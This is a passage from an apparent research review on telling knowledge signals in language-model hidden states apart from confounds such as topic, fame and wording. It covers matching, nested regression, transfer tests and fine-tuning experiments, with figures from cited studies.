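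Researchers can also test whether a correction worked. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* compares confound regression with two ways of balancing the data to correct for two confounds, sex and recruitment site. For each method, the study tests whether brain scans predict alcohol misuse, whether they predict sex and site, and whether sex and site predict alcohol misuse.

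The same tests work for topic and knowledge. Matching breaks the link between topic and label, so a predictor that uses only the topic should fall to an AUROC of 0.5. Confound regression weakens the link between topic and hidden state, so researchers can test it by checking whether a new probe can still predict the topic from the corrected hidden state.

### Adding hidden states to a baseline

Some researchers keep all the questions and ask whether hidden states improve a prediction that already uses the confounds. They fit one model with the confounds alone and another with the confounds and hidden states, then compare the two on new questions. Statisticians call these nested models because the second contains everything in the first. With a probe score s and confounds c, a nested logistic regression is

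log(P(known) / (1 − P(known))) = α + γ·c + βs

The first model leaves out βs. The confounds could account for all of the second model's score, so the evidence is its improvement over the first model's score.

This differs from Kazei's comparison, which subtracts the best separate baseline's accuracy from the probe's. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a baseline of token probabilities and question features predicted correctness on logic questions with an AUROC of 0.681, and hidden states alone reached 0.683. Adding the hidden states to the baseline raised its AUROC by about 0.05, so they must have contained some information that the baseline lacked. Subtracting the two separate scores would suggest that the hidden states add almost nothing.

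Putting everything into one regression can fail because hidden states contain far more numbers than there are question features. In that study, the hidden states contained 24,576 numbers, and the handful of question features at first received only 0.011% of the weight. The combined predictor performed like a probe on hidden states alone, so the author compressed the hidden states before adding the features. Kazei also compressed hidden states, from 2,048 numbers to 16, because a probe could otherwise have memorised the 784 questions.

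*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) divides each standardised block of numbers by the square root of its length to account for the difference in size. Its baseline combines up to five blocks of information that don't come from hidden states. For text, it uses single words, pairs of words and short sequences of characters. The paper fits the vocabulary and every other transformation only on the training data, for the same reason as in confound regression.

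Hidden states appear to add less when the baseline is better. In the study of logic questions, they improved the AUROC by 0.05 over the simpler baseline, but by only 0.014 (interval from −0.023 to 0.050) when the baseline included a word-based classifier of the first 48 generated tokens. The improvement of 0.05 therefore came largely from information that was also available in the text.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, used nested regressions to study how Gemma 3 27B checks its own answers to trivia questions. A regression using only the answer's probability had an AUROC of 0.668 for predicting whether the model would later endorse that answer. Adding the model's stated confidence raised this to 0.832. Among wrong answers alone, probability predicted no better than chance (0.481), but stated confidence still reached 0.737, so the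 difference between right and wrong answers can't fully explain the result.

They also tried to predict which wrong answers the model would correct when it changed its answer. A probe on the hidden state just after the original answer had an AUROC of 0.614, compared with 0.475 for a baseline that used probabilities, stated confidence and the model's verdict on its own answer. The probe uses information that these measures lack, but the baseline did not include the question's topic or difficulty. Errors on easier questions may be easier to correct, which could explain some or all of the probe's advantage.

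### Confounds that nobody measured

Stratification, matching and regression can remove only differences that the researcher has measured. An unmeasured property could still produce the result, but the researcher can calculate how much it would have to differ between known and unknown items. The formula for items from two sources applies here too. Within a stratum, a property that occurs in 60% of the known items and 40% of the unknown ones could produce an AUROC of 0.60. An AUROC of 0.90 would require a much larger difference, for example 90% and 10%, which a researcher is much less likely to overlook.

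### Matching on confidence

Adding more variables can also make the comparison worse. Suppose a model is confident about 90 of 100 known items and 10 of 100 unknown ones because it usually recognises when it has recalled a fact. A probe that detects this confidence has an AUROC of 0.90. Matching on confidence keeps only these items:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 10 | 10 |
| Not confident | 10 | 10 |

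The probe's AUROC is now 0.5, so the probe adds nothing to a measure of confidence. This doesn't mean that the probe doesn't detect knowledge, since the matching removed the signal it used to do so. Kumaran and colleagues wanted to answer the narrower question of whether a probe adds anything to a measure of confidence, so it made sense for them to include confidence in the baseline.

Matching closely on recall strength causes a similar problem. If an item counts as known when the model answers it correctly in more than half of its attempts, known and unknown items can't have the same measured recall strength. A researcher can still compare items just above and just below the threshold, but their labels will depend partly on luck.

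### Lucky guesses in difficult cells

Matching can also concentrate labelling errors. Suppose the model knows only 20 of 1,000 facts on an obscure topic and guesses the others correctly 2% of the time. It will get about 20 of the other 980 right by luck, so about half of the 40 items labelled known will be guesses. On a topic where it knows 800 of 1,000 facts, the same 2% rate would add only four guesses, or 0.5% of the items labelled known.

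In the full set of 2,000 questions, the lucky guesses would be less than 3% of the known items. If the researcher kept 40 known and 40 unknown items from each topic to give the topics equal weight, their share would rise to about 25%. Even a perfect detector of knowledge would then have an AUROC of 0.75 on the obscure topic, because half of that topic's known items would be lucky guesses, which the detector would score as unknown. The researcher could easily mistake this low score for evidence that the probe works poorly on obscure subjects.

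If these guesses were independent, requiring two correct answers would remove most of them, since fewer than one of the 980 unknown facts would pass both times. To keep the comparison fair, the researcher would have to apply the same rule to both topics and check how many items it removes from each cell.

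## Does success on new topics or datasets rule the confounds out?

Many researchers train a probe on one kind of question, test it on another without retraining, and treat success as evidence that the probe detects knowledge. They do this because the new questions may not share the confounds of the old ones, so the test might remove even confounds that nobody measured, which matching cannot do.

### The argument from transfer

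The argument runs as follows:

1. A probe that had only learned a quirk of its training questions would fail on other questions.
2. This probe succeeds on other questions.
3. Therefore, it detects knowledge.

*How Much is Left?* (2026) uses the first premise in almost these words, for probes that predict how much more text a model will write. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Its probe predicts whether a model will solve a maths problem. The probe was trained on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but did nearly as well on olympiad problems as a probe trained on those. The paper takes this as a sign that the probe captures general properties of the hidden state rather than surface cues.

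The premises rule out only quirks found only in the training set. Some problems are harder than others in both sets, so a probe that estimates difficulty would pass the same test.

Fame can carry over in the same way. Suppose half of a trivia set is about famous subjects, and the model answers 80% of those questions and 20% of the others. In a second set, about birth years, it answers 70% and 30%. By the rule for two equally large groups, a score that measures only fame has an AUROC of 0.80 on the first set and 0.70 on the second. A researcher would probably report this as good transfer with a modest loss. If the second set contained only famous people, the AUROC would fall to 0.5. Transfer is therefore evidence against a confound only when that confound does not predict the label in the new questions.

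### P(IK) outside trivia

Kadavath and colleagues tested transfer in 2022 with P(IK), their 52-billion-parameter model's trained estimate of whether it would answer correctly. These are the AUROCs after training on trivia alone and after training on every task except GSM8K:

| Test task | Trained on trivia | Trained on all but GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
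| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The researchers called this partial generalisation. P(IK) transferred best to arithmetic, where it did better than on trivia itself, perhaps because it is easy to see how hard a sum is. More varied training also helped on GSM8K, which neither version had trained on. The variety may have made it harder for the model to rely on the quirks of trivia, but the added tasks included arithmetic, which could have taught it what makes a calculation hard.

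The probabilities transferred worse than the ranking. On story completion, the trivia-trained model gave low probabilities to nearly everything. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.431, which is worse than the 0.25 that always predicting 50% would have given.

### From trivia to cities and medals

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probe on trivia questions and tested it on five other datasets. Three are factual: which country a city is in, what year a notable person was born, and which country won a given Olympic event. The other two are simple arithmetic and GSM8K.

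They also transferred the text classifier that had slightly outperformed the probe on trivia, a logistic regression on text vectors from a separate model, and asked each model to state its confidence. Averaged over the six models, the AUROCs were:

| Test set | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (new questions) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
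| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On people and cities, the probe kept far more of its performance than the text classifier did. This is better evidence than the trivia result, because the hidden states must have contained something useful that the text classifier had not learned to use. But on medals, the text classifier scored higher than the probe for Qwen 2.5 7B (0.622 against 0.586), although the paper describes the probe as the strongest method there. On arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence scored higher than the probe (0.913 against 0.835).

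Part of the probe's advantage may come from its simplicity. The team also tried a more flexible text classifier, made of many small decision trees. It averaged 0.86 on trivia, better than either method in the table, but only 0.57 on the new topic, notable people, where it did worse than the simpler text classifier given the same input. The probe is simpler than both text classifiers because it only takes the difference between two averages, so a fairer baseline would apply the same method to the text vectors.

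Fame could still explain the results on the factual sets. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers, the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest, and those of the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith scored lowest. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was for A. A. Milne, whose birth year the model missed by ten years. The researchers interpret the pattern as confidence, but a familiarity detector would produce it too, and these extreme cases are too few to show which explanation is right.

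The arithmetic result is the hardest to explain by famous names. A probe trained on trivia reached an AUROC of at least 0.78 on arithmetic for every model. But sums with larger numbers are harder and also rarer in ordinary text, so the probe might be detecting difficulty or unfamiliar input in general. A baseline that only counted digits would show how much of the 0.83 AUROC digit count alone could explain.

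### Transferring the baseline

The cities result shows why a question-only baseline has to be transferred to the new dataset along with the probe. The probe scored 0.84, which is 0.34 above chance. After the same change of dataset, the text classifier scored 0.18 above chance, which leaves 0.16 of the probe's advantage to be explained in another way.

A text classifier trained and tested only on trivia can't provide this comparison, because its score doesn't show which of its cues also work on cities. Text cues alone can transfer very well, as they did for the word-count classifier that scored 0.89–0.91 between SelfAware and KUQ. A low score from a transferred text classifier is less conclusive, because the classifier may have overfitted to the old questions. It therefore helps to train a second text classifier on the new dataset. If it scores near 0.5, the new questions contain few cues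 that it can detect, and the probe's success is harder to attribute to text cues.

A transfer test can also remove one confound and leave another. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) trained a probe on SelfAware, using the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, and tested it on questions about countries. Half of the countries were real and prominent, and half were invented. Both halves used the same question templates, and the unanswerable questions shared no vocabulary or genre with SelfAware's philosophical ones. The probe's AUROC was 0.76. Training on the country questions and testing on SelfAware gave 0.64.

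Shared wording can't explain this result, but familiarity might. The real countries have familiar names, unlike the invented ones, and SelfAware's answerable questions come from factual datasets full of real names. The paper does not claim to have ruled out the confound.

### Leaving out topics, datasets and entities

In a leave-one-topic-out test, the researcher trains the probe on all topics but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each topic. The probe therefore can't have learned the known rate of the topic it is tested on. Testing this way can remove a large part of a text classifier's success, as it did on ParaRel. The test doesn't control for differences within a topic, such as fame, difficulty and finer subtopics.

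The researcher has to compute the AUROC separately for each held-out topic. Suppose a model knows 80% of the answers on one topic and 20% on another of the same size, and a predictor scores every question with the fraction of answers the model knows on the training topic. Every question then scores 0.2 when the first topic is held out and 0.8 when the second is. The AUROC is 0.5 on each topic, as it should be for a predictor that can't tell questions within a topic apart. If the researcher pools the scores, the AUROC is 0.20, and the predictor appears to have learned the labels backwards.

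Leaving a whole dataset out of training and testing on it rules out cues specific to one source, such as its length, phrasing or answer key, but not cues that the datasets share, including any that come from building the two groups in the same way. The choice of layer can also leak information from the held-out data. Kamiński and colleagues ran such a test and reported the layer that did best on the held-out data, but they called the result an optimistic upper bound because choosing that layer required the held-out labels.

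A grouped split puts all questions about the same entity in either training or test. Without grouping, a probe could use a person's name to predict that the model will do as well as it did on the training questions about that person. For example, if a dataset has five questions about each person and the researcher randomly assigns 80% of the questions to training, a test question has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) that at least one other question about the same person is in the training set.

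Success on new topics or datasets does not rule out fame as a confound, because the new names can also be famous or obscure. It does not rule out cues in the answers either. In a dataset about cities, every test city can be new while the same countries recur as answers. If the model knows French towns better than Chadian ones, the probe can learn this pattern from the training towns and apply it to the new ones.

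Wording and length also remain confounds when whole groups are held out of training. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) tested whether hidden states show that a passage answers a question, using only documents absent from training. When both labels counted equally, a classifier given only the word counts of the question and passage had a lower error than the hidden states of either language model, Qwen or Gemma. With the labels in their original proportions, only Qwen's hidden states did better than the classifier.

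None of these designs changes the link between a subject's fame and the model's knowledge of it. To separate the two, researchers still need to group the held-out questions by popularity and make comparisons within each group, or use a new dataset in which the model knows famous subjects no better than obscure ones.

### When a probe fails to transfer

If success on new questions doesn't prove that a probe detects knowledge, failure doesn't prove that the model lacks a knowledge signal. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, reported an early failure. Their probes looked for claims in a model's output that the text in its prompt did not support, so the test concerned the use of supplied information and not recall. They trained probes on three tasks and tested each on the others. The F1 scores were:

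| Test task | Trained on the same task | Trained on one other task | Random guessing at the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.70 | 0.65–0.67 | 0.43 |
| Dialogue | 0.93 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.86 | 0.06–0.71 | 0.71 |

F1 depends heavily on how common the errors are. If a share r of the responses contain an error, flagging every response gives an F1 of 2r/(1 + r). For dialogue, r was about 0.70, so flagging everything would score roughly 0.82. The transferred probes' score of 0.84 is hardly better than that, even though it looks high. The probes did transfer to news summaries, where they nearly matched the probe trained on news summaries.

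The researchers suggest that the probes may have failed because each overfitted to confounds in its own task, or because there is no consistent signal to find. More recent probes also transfer unevenly. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), probes trained on one dataset of unsupported claims had AUROCs of 0.84–0.94 on another dataset's question answering but 0.64–0.70 on its summaries, even though the training data included summaries.

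A third possibility is that the signal transfers but the cut-off doesn't. An F1 of 0.06 on restaurant descriptions means the probe missed nearly all the errors. This would happen even with a perfect ranking if every score had shifted below the cut-off. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) found such a shift in directions learned from reading tests. The directions' F1 on SelfAware rose from 46–57% with the old cut-off to 71–79% after recalibration. On Moreno Cencerrado's city questions, the trivia probe for Ministral 8B had an AUROC of 0.84, but its accuracy was 50% with a cut-off from trivia.

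Transfer also depends on the layer. For Llama 3.3 70B on GSM8K, the trivia probe scored 0.499, which is chance, at the layer that had worked best for trivia, but 0.625 at another layer. Kamiński and colleagues found that transfer scores between maths and a reading test ranged from 0.66 to 0.94 across models with one choice of layers, and from 0.38 to 0.94 with another.

Comparing directions can mislead in the same way, because two probes' directions can be nearly at right angles and still share a knowledge signal. Moreno Cencerrado's team found that the directions learned from their smaller datasets were mostly close to right angles to each other, which suggests that the probes had learned different things. They concluded that some directions reflect cues specific to a dataset. But suppose two probes' directions each combine the same knowledge vector d with a different confound three times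 as long, with d and the two confounds all at right angles. The cosine between the two directions is then 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so they are 84 degrees apart even though both contain d.

Retraining the probe on the new questions helps to distinguish a missing signal from a badly fitted probe. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used this approach with true and false statements. They altered the statements with typos, unusual word order, negation or translation, then trained and tested probes on the altered text. Across more than 2,000 probes and ten models, true and false statements generally became harder to separate as the text became less like ordinary training text. They measured this by perplexity:

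PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

P is the probability the model gives each of the N tokens, so surprising text has high perplexity. The probes had trained on the altered text, so a direction fitted to the original wording can't explain the decline.

Negation was an exception. Earlier researchers had found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. When Haller and colleagues trained a nonlinear probe on negated statements, it separated them about as well as the originals. They concluded that the earlier failure came from the trained probe, not the model's representations.

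The signal also varied by topic. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was strong at first for sociology, marketing and world history, but it survived most alterations only for sociology and marketing, and fell sharply for world history. The model's familiarity with a topic's text, measured by perplexity, did not explain these differences. If knowledge signals vary as much, a probe's success on one held-out topic is a poor guide to its success on another.

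A retrained probe can learn the new dataset's confounds. Kamiński and colleagues took probes trained on single questions and applied them to conversations in which a user gradually reveals what a task requires, to detect whether the user had said enough. In the middle and later layers, these probes had AUROCs of only 0.20–0.55 for three of four models. Probes trained on other conversations reached about 0.93, so the hidden states contained the information. But a word-based classifier of the user's messages did equally well, so the retrained probes may have detected only the wording.

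Kazei trained correctness probes for three models on one dataset and tested them on another, using ConfabQA, TriviaQA and PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity. The probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of its advantage over always predicting the more common label, while those for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B lost most of theirs. If cues in the questions were enough to explain Llama's result, the other two probes should have transferred better, unless those cues predict Llama's errors more consistently.

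Kazei points out that Llama's developer trained it to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently but wrongly, and that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. This training might have given Llama a more general signal, but that signal could still partly reflect fame or difficulty.

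## Can knowledge be changed while the question stays the same?

Instead of changing the questions, as transfer tests do, researchers can teach the model the answer to a question it couldn't answer before. If the training works, the same question serves as an unknown item before it and a known item after it. The question's topic, wording, source and popularity stay the same, as does its difficulty for other models.

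A predictor that uses only the question's text has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on these before-and-after pairs, as it does on repeated attempts at one question. But training changes the model's parameters, so unlike in repeated attempts, the hidden state before the answer can change along with the knowledge. This makes the design the strongest available, provided the researcher can separate the effect of the new fact from training's other effects.

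### Two hundred invented facts

In the ideal experiment, the researcher invents the facts and randomly chooses which ones the model learns. Suppose a researcher invents 100 people, each with a birthplace and an employer. For each person, the researcher tosses a coin to choose which fact to put in the training text and withholds the other. The chosen facts appear 1, 4, 16 or 64 times, with 25 people at each frequency. The researcher has already trained a probe on ordinary trivia and doesn't adjust it.

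Before training, the probe puts 20 of the 100 chosen facts on the known side of its cut-off, and 20 of the 100 withheld ones. These could be the results afterwards:

| Times the fact appeared | Chosen facts answered correctly | Chosen facts the probe scores as known | Withheld facts the probe scores as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| 4 | 10 of 25 | 16 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
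| 16 | 20 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 11 of 25 |
| 64 | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| All | 57 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

Comparing the chosen facts before and after training gives an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.70 − 0.20)/2, or 0.75. But the count for the withheld facts also rose, from 20 to 40 in 100, although the model was not trained on them. The effect of learning the fact itself is the difference between the two changes, (70 − 20) − (40 − 20) = 30 facts in 100. Comparing the chosen facts with the withheld facts after training gives an AUROC of 0.65.

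The coin toss applies to facts rather than people, and every name appears equally often with a chosen fact and a withheld one. A probe that detects only familiar names would therefore have an AUROC of 0.5. If the researcher had instead trained the model on 50 people and withheld the other 50, such a probe could have scored well.

The researcher can also check whether the gap between chosen and withheld facts grows with the number of exposures. Here it grows from 2 to 11 as the model learns more of the answers. If the gap were the same in every row, the probe would probably be detecting something that a single exposure can create. To rule out chance, the researcher can repeat the coin tosses many times in software and recompute the gap each time. A total gap of 30 would occur in less than 1% of these trials.

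The comparison should include every chosen fact, even those the model failed to learn. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that models learn a fact faster in fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of text) if their parameters already contain it in a form they can't easily recall. Invented facts aren't stored beforehand, but some, such as a Polish birthplace for someone with a Polish name, are still easier to learn or guess than others. Comparing learned facts with unlearned ones would therefore make difficulty a confound again.

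The test questions must also differ from the training sentences, or the model may only be completing a memorised string. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which teaches a small model both invented and real facts, checked for this and found 52 training sentences that began with the exact words of a test prompt. For real facts, it first confirmed that the model couldn't answer the questions. It also required the model to answer another question from the same domain, because a score of zero could come from a badly formatted prompt.

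*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) uses part of this design. It uses continued pre-training (more training on plain text) to teach the model some invented facts and leaves the rest unknown. But it aims to measure how later training on unknown facts causes errors, not to test a probe.

### Seven models learn new answers

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's judgement of what it can answer keeps up when it learns new facts. They asked each model whether it could answer a question correctly and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies:

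J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

They then fine-tuned seven models on questions and answers. The table shows AUROCs for J as a predictor of correct answers. The last column shows the results after further training on the yes-or-no judgement itself.

| Model | Accuracy before and after | AUROC before | AUROC after | After judgement training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
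| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Accuracy rose in all seven models, while AUROC fell in six. Most of the falls were small, and the two smallest models were already close to chance. Qwen2.5-3B was the exception, gaining 12 points of accuracy and losing 0.220 of AUROC. Its AUROC fell to 0.519 again in a separate experiment that marked answers by exact match, so the drop is unlikely to be a fluke of one run. The safest conclusion from the whole table is that learning new answers did not noticeably improve any model's judgement.

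### Did the judgement rely on the question, or did training damage it?

One explanation is that the judgement never depended on the model's knowledge. A model might answer no whenever a question looks hard, which is accurate as long as it gets hard questions wrong. After it learns some of the answers, those questions still look hard, so it still answers no and is now wrong. Another explanation is that the judgement did depend on knowledge, but fine-tuning damaged the signal or the model's ability to express it.

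A suitable control would be a set of questions that the model did not train on and whose result, right or wrong, did not change. A judgement based on the question would do as well on them as before, while a damaged one would do worse. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) has part of this control, because it keeps a group of well-known facts out of training to measure forgetting. Testing the judgement would also require a group of unknown facts. Fu and colleagues don't state whether their figures for the seven models come from trained or new questions, so that table can't show whether the judgement was based on the question or damaged.

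Their more detailed experiment on Qwen2.5-7B reports both. They trained the model on 5,000 trivia questions and kept 1,000 others for testing:

| Questions | Accuracy before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.680 → 0.874 | 0.702 → 0.458 |
| Held out | 0.672 → 0.546 | 0.688 → 0.519 |

The fall on held-out questions looks like damage, but the model also forgot at least 126 of the answers. A judgement based only on the question would be wrong about those too. Suppose that J ranks the questions exactly as before, and that the model forgot 126 answers at random and learned none. The 454 unknown items would then be the 328 old ones, on which the AUROC is still 0.688, and the 126 forgotten ones, on which it is 0.5:

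(328 × 0.688 + 126 × 0.5) / 454 = 0.64

Forgetting would therefore explain only about a third of the fall to 0.519. The model also said yes to almost every question after training, so its judgement had clearly changed.

Forgetting alone could explain the repeat runs, though. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the model three more times with larger batches (more examples per update). Held-out accuracy averaged 0.521 and AUROC averaged 0.627. Assuming no damage, the same calculation predicts an AUROC of 0.63. The amount of damage seems to depend on the details of the fine-tuning.

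A gentler method gives better evidence of damage. The researchers took answers that the model had generated, replaced only the wrong words, and trained the model only on the answer words. Held-out accuracy stayed about the same (0.679), but AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.603. Accuracy could miss some forgetting if the model learned equally many other answers. Even so, AUROC should have fallen less if the model's judgement were based only on the question.

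Fu and colleagues also edited 200 facts with MEMIT, a method that writes facts directly into a model's parameters. Accuracy on those facts rose from 3.5% to 64%. On 1,000 untouched questions, accuracy barely changed and AUROC fell only from 0.726 to 0.709, so the edit did little general damage. But on the edited facts, the judgement separated the 128 correct answers from the 72 wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.553 (standard error about 0.04), which is not reliably better than chance. The AUROC on these facts before the edit, 0.594, is imprecise because the model had only seven of the 200 right.

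This result suggests that the model's judgement did not reflect the new facts even when its general judgement was nearly intact. But the edited facts and the untouched questions came from different datasets, and the judgement might work poorly on the edited facts' dataset anyway. Comparing the edited facts with randomly chosen unedited facts from the same dataset would settle this. If J rose no more for the edited facts than for the unedited ones, the judgement would not be responding to the new knowledge.

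### Training the judgement to keep up

Judgement training raised the AUROC above its original level in all seven models. This doesn't show that the damaged signal had survived, because the training could have taught the models to estimate difficulty.

Fu and colleagues designed a version that makes this shortcut harder. They saved copies of the model as it learned the answers, then trained a separate judgement component to predict which questions each copy would get right. A later copy could know the answer to a question that an early copy didn't, so the question's text alone couldn't predict both labels. The component reached an AUROC of 0.770 on held-out questions, and a further stage that rewarded good judgements and suitable responses raised it to 0.809.

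The component could still have learned a different shortcut. The final copy answered 97% of the trained questions correctly, so the component could predict most of that copy's labels just by recognising that it was a late one. The researchers could have exposed this shortcut by including questions withheld from every copy in the judgement training, but they did not. The held-out test can't expose it, because a good estimate of difficulty also scores well on questions the model was never taught. An existing method of training confidence reached 0.810 on the original model, before it learned any new facts.

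Fu and colleagues also changed the context while keeping the question and the parameters the same. They placed short texts before 1,460 questions, excluding any text that contained the answer:

| Text before the question | Average J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 41% |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 42% |
| Related words | 0.674 | 48% |
| Correct related sentences | 0.677 | 51% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.772 | 40% |

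Unrelated words greatly lowered the model's confidence without making it less accurate, and false sentences raised its confidence the most. On another 1,149 questions, the model got all 16 sampled answers wrong. Its average J was 0.808 when it nearly always repeated the same wrong answer and 0.413 when its answers varied. The trained judgement therefore responds to cues that can change while the model's knowledge stays the same. Fu and colleagues did not run these tests on the original model, so they don't know whether judgement training created this sensitivity.

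### Learning about events that never happened

Other experiments use invented subjects as permanently unknown items, but researchers can also teach models about them. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write about them in five styles, such as news articles and blog posts. GPT-4o also wrote questions about each document, and the researchers tested models only on the questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer without the document.

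They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on documents about two thirds of the events, mixed with ordinary web text, and tested it on multiple-choice questions about all of them:

| Events | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training text | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Withheld | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

Comparison with the withheld events shows that only about half a point of the 13.4-point gain is clearly specific to the events in the training text. Without this comparison, a researcher could have attributed the whole gain to new knowledge. The model must have learned mostly general patterns, such as the style of the correct answers. It also learned to avoid "Western and Eastern", a wrong option that appeared in about a third of the questions. Avoiding this option accounted for 26% of the newly correct answers on trained events and 30% on withheld ones.

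The model may therefore know a fact that was withheld from its training, or not know one that it was trained on. When the researchers trained the model on short outlines of the events instead of full documents, it memorised the outlines almost completely but improved least on the questions. A probing experiment needs the random assignment and a test that the model can't pass by recognising a likely option.

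Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used the same dataset with open questions. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on half of the question-and-answer pairs, which raised its accuracy from 1.45% to 51.64%. They measured its judgement by

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model says it knows the answer when it answers correctly, and the false alarm rate is how often it says so when it answers incorrectly. Φ⁻¹ converts each rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution, and d′ is the difference between them, so a d′ of zero is chance. After the model learned the facts, its d′ was only 0.20. The researchers then trained its judgement on real trivia, and its d′ on the invented events rose to 0.65. If confidence is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers, these figures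 correspond to AUROCs of about 0.56 and 0.68.

This is close to the ideal experiment, since the judgement training involved no invented events. Park and colleagues argue that familiarity can't explain the result because the model had no earlier knowledge of the events, but fine-tuning made half of the questions familiar. An accuracy of about 50% suggests that the known items were mostly questions the model had trained on, so it could have said yes when it recognised a question, without detecting that it had the answer. To test this, the researchers could show the model the other half of the questions during training without their answers, so that both halves would be familiar but only one would be known.

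### Counting exposures in open training data

Some developers publish a model's full training text, so researchers can count how often a fact appeared in it and don't have to teach the model anything new. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 models with up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia. They marked mentions of each person, place or other entity, including indirect ones such as "the team". The number of passages that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer tracked the models' accuracy better than page views did.

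They also saved thousands of copies during training, so researchers can find questions that change from unknown to known without any fine-tuning, and some that change back. The largest model forgot some facts that had appeared in more than 1,000 passages and learned some that had appeared in ten or fewer. Gottesman and colleagues point out that the effect of frequency is mixed up with when a fact appears and how the text words it. For example, among questions about very frequent facts, those answered correctly more often had passages that named both entities outright.

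In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) divided questions from two datasets by whether the answer appeared in the training text of nanochat, a family of small open models. They searched the text for each answer and had a language model discard coincidental matches. The larger nanochat models' closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than 50 documents as for those found in 1–5. One of these models was right about 1% of the time on questions whose answers the researchers couldn't find in the text.

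These groups differ in more than exposure, however. When the researchers gave a 1.9-billion-parameter model a passage containing the answer, it still did better on questions whose answers were in its training text:

| Marking method | Answer in training text | Answer not found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 67.2% | 55.4% |
| Judged by a language model | 73.6% | 68.8% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that stored knowledge helps the model use the passage, but the questions may also differ in difficulty. The gap is more than twice as large under exact match, which suggests that many of the missing answers have wordings that are hard to match. The search for answers in the training text also used string matching, so it would have missed some of the same answers.

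Researchers can compare rare facts that appear in training before a copy of the model is saved with rare facts that appear after, as in Wang and colleagues' design for membership inference. This comes closer to random assignment if the developer shuffled the text. *LMEnt* makes the comparison possible with an index that links each passage to its training step, but small models learn few of the facts that appear only once or twice.

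### Traces of the training itself

Even random assignment can't separate the effect of knowing a fact from the effect of how the model learned it. The model learns the facts chosen for training after everything else, and often from text with a recognisable style. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models to accept false facts, then used probes to tell those facts from true ones. A probe could succeed by detecting synthetic text or the order of the training data. The paper therefore implanted true facts as well and included them in the probe's training data, so that being implanted no longer indicated that a fact was false.

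A researcher testing for knowledge could likewise train the model on passages about the withheld facts in the same style and at the same time, but leave out the answers. To check for recency, they could teach some facts early and others late, then compare early and late facts the model recalls equally well. A probe that detects knowledge should give both groups about the same score.

Facts learned in fine-tuning may also be stored differently from those learned in pre-training, the original training on a large body of text. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews earlier findings that fine-tuning teaches new facts slowly and that a model taught "A is B" often can't infer "B is A". It also finds that models become able to recall a fact and to recognise it at different points in training. A probe built on pre-trained facts could therefore fail on newly taught ones even if it does detect ordinary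 knowledge. If it succeeded on them with the controls in place, the result would be much harder to attribute to a confound.

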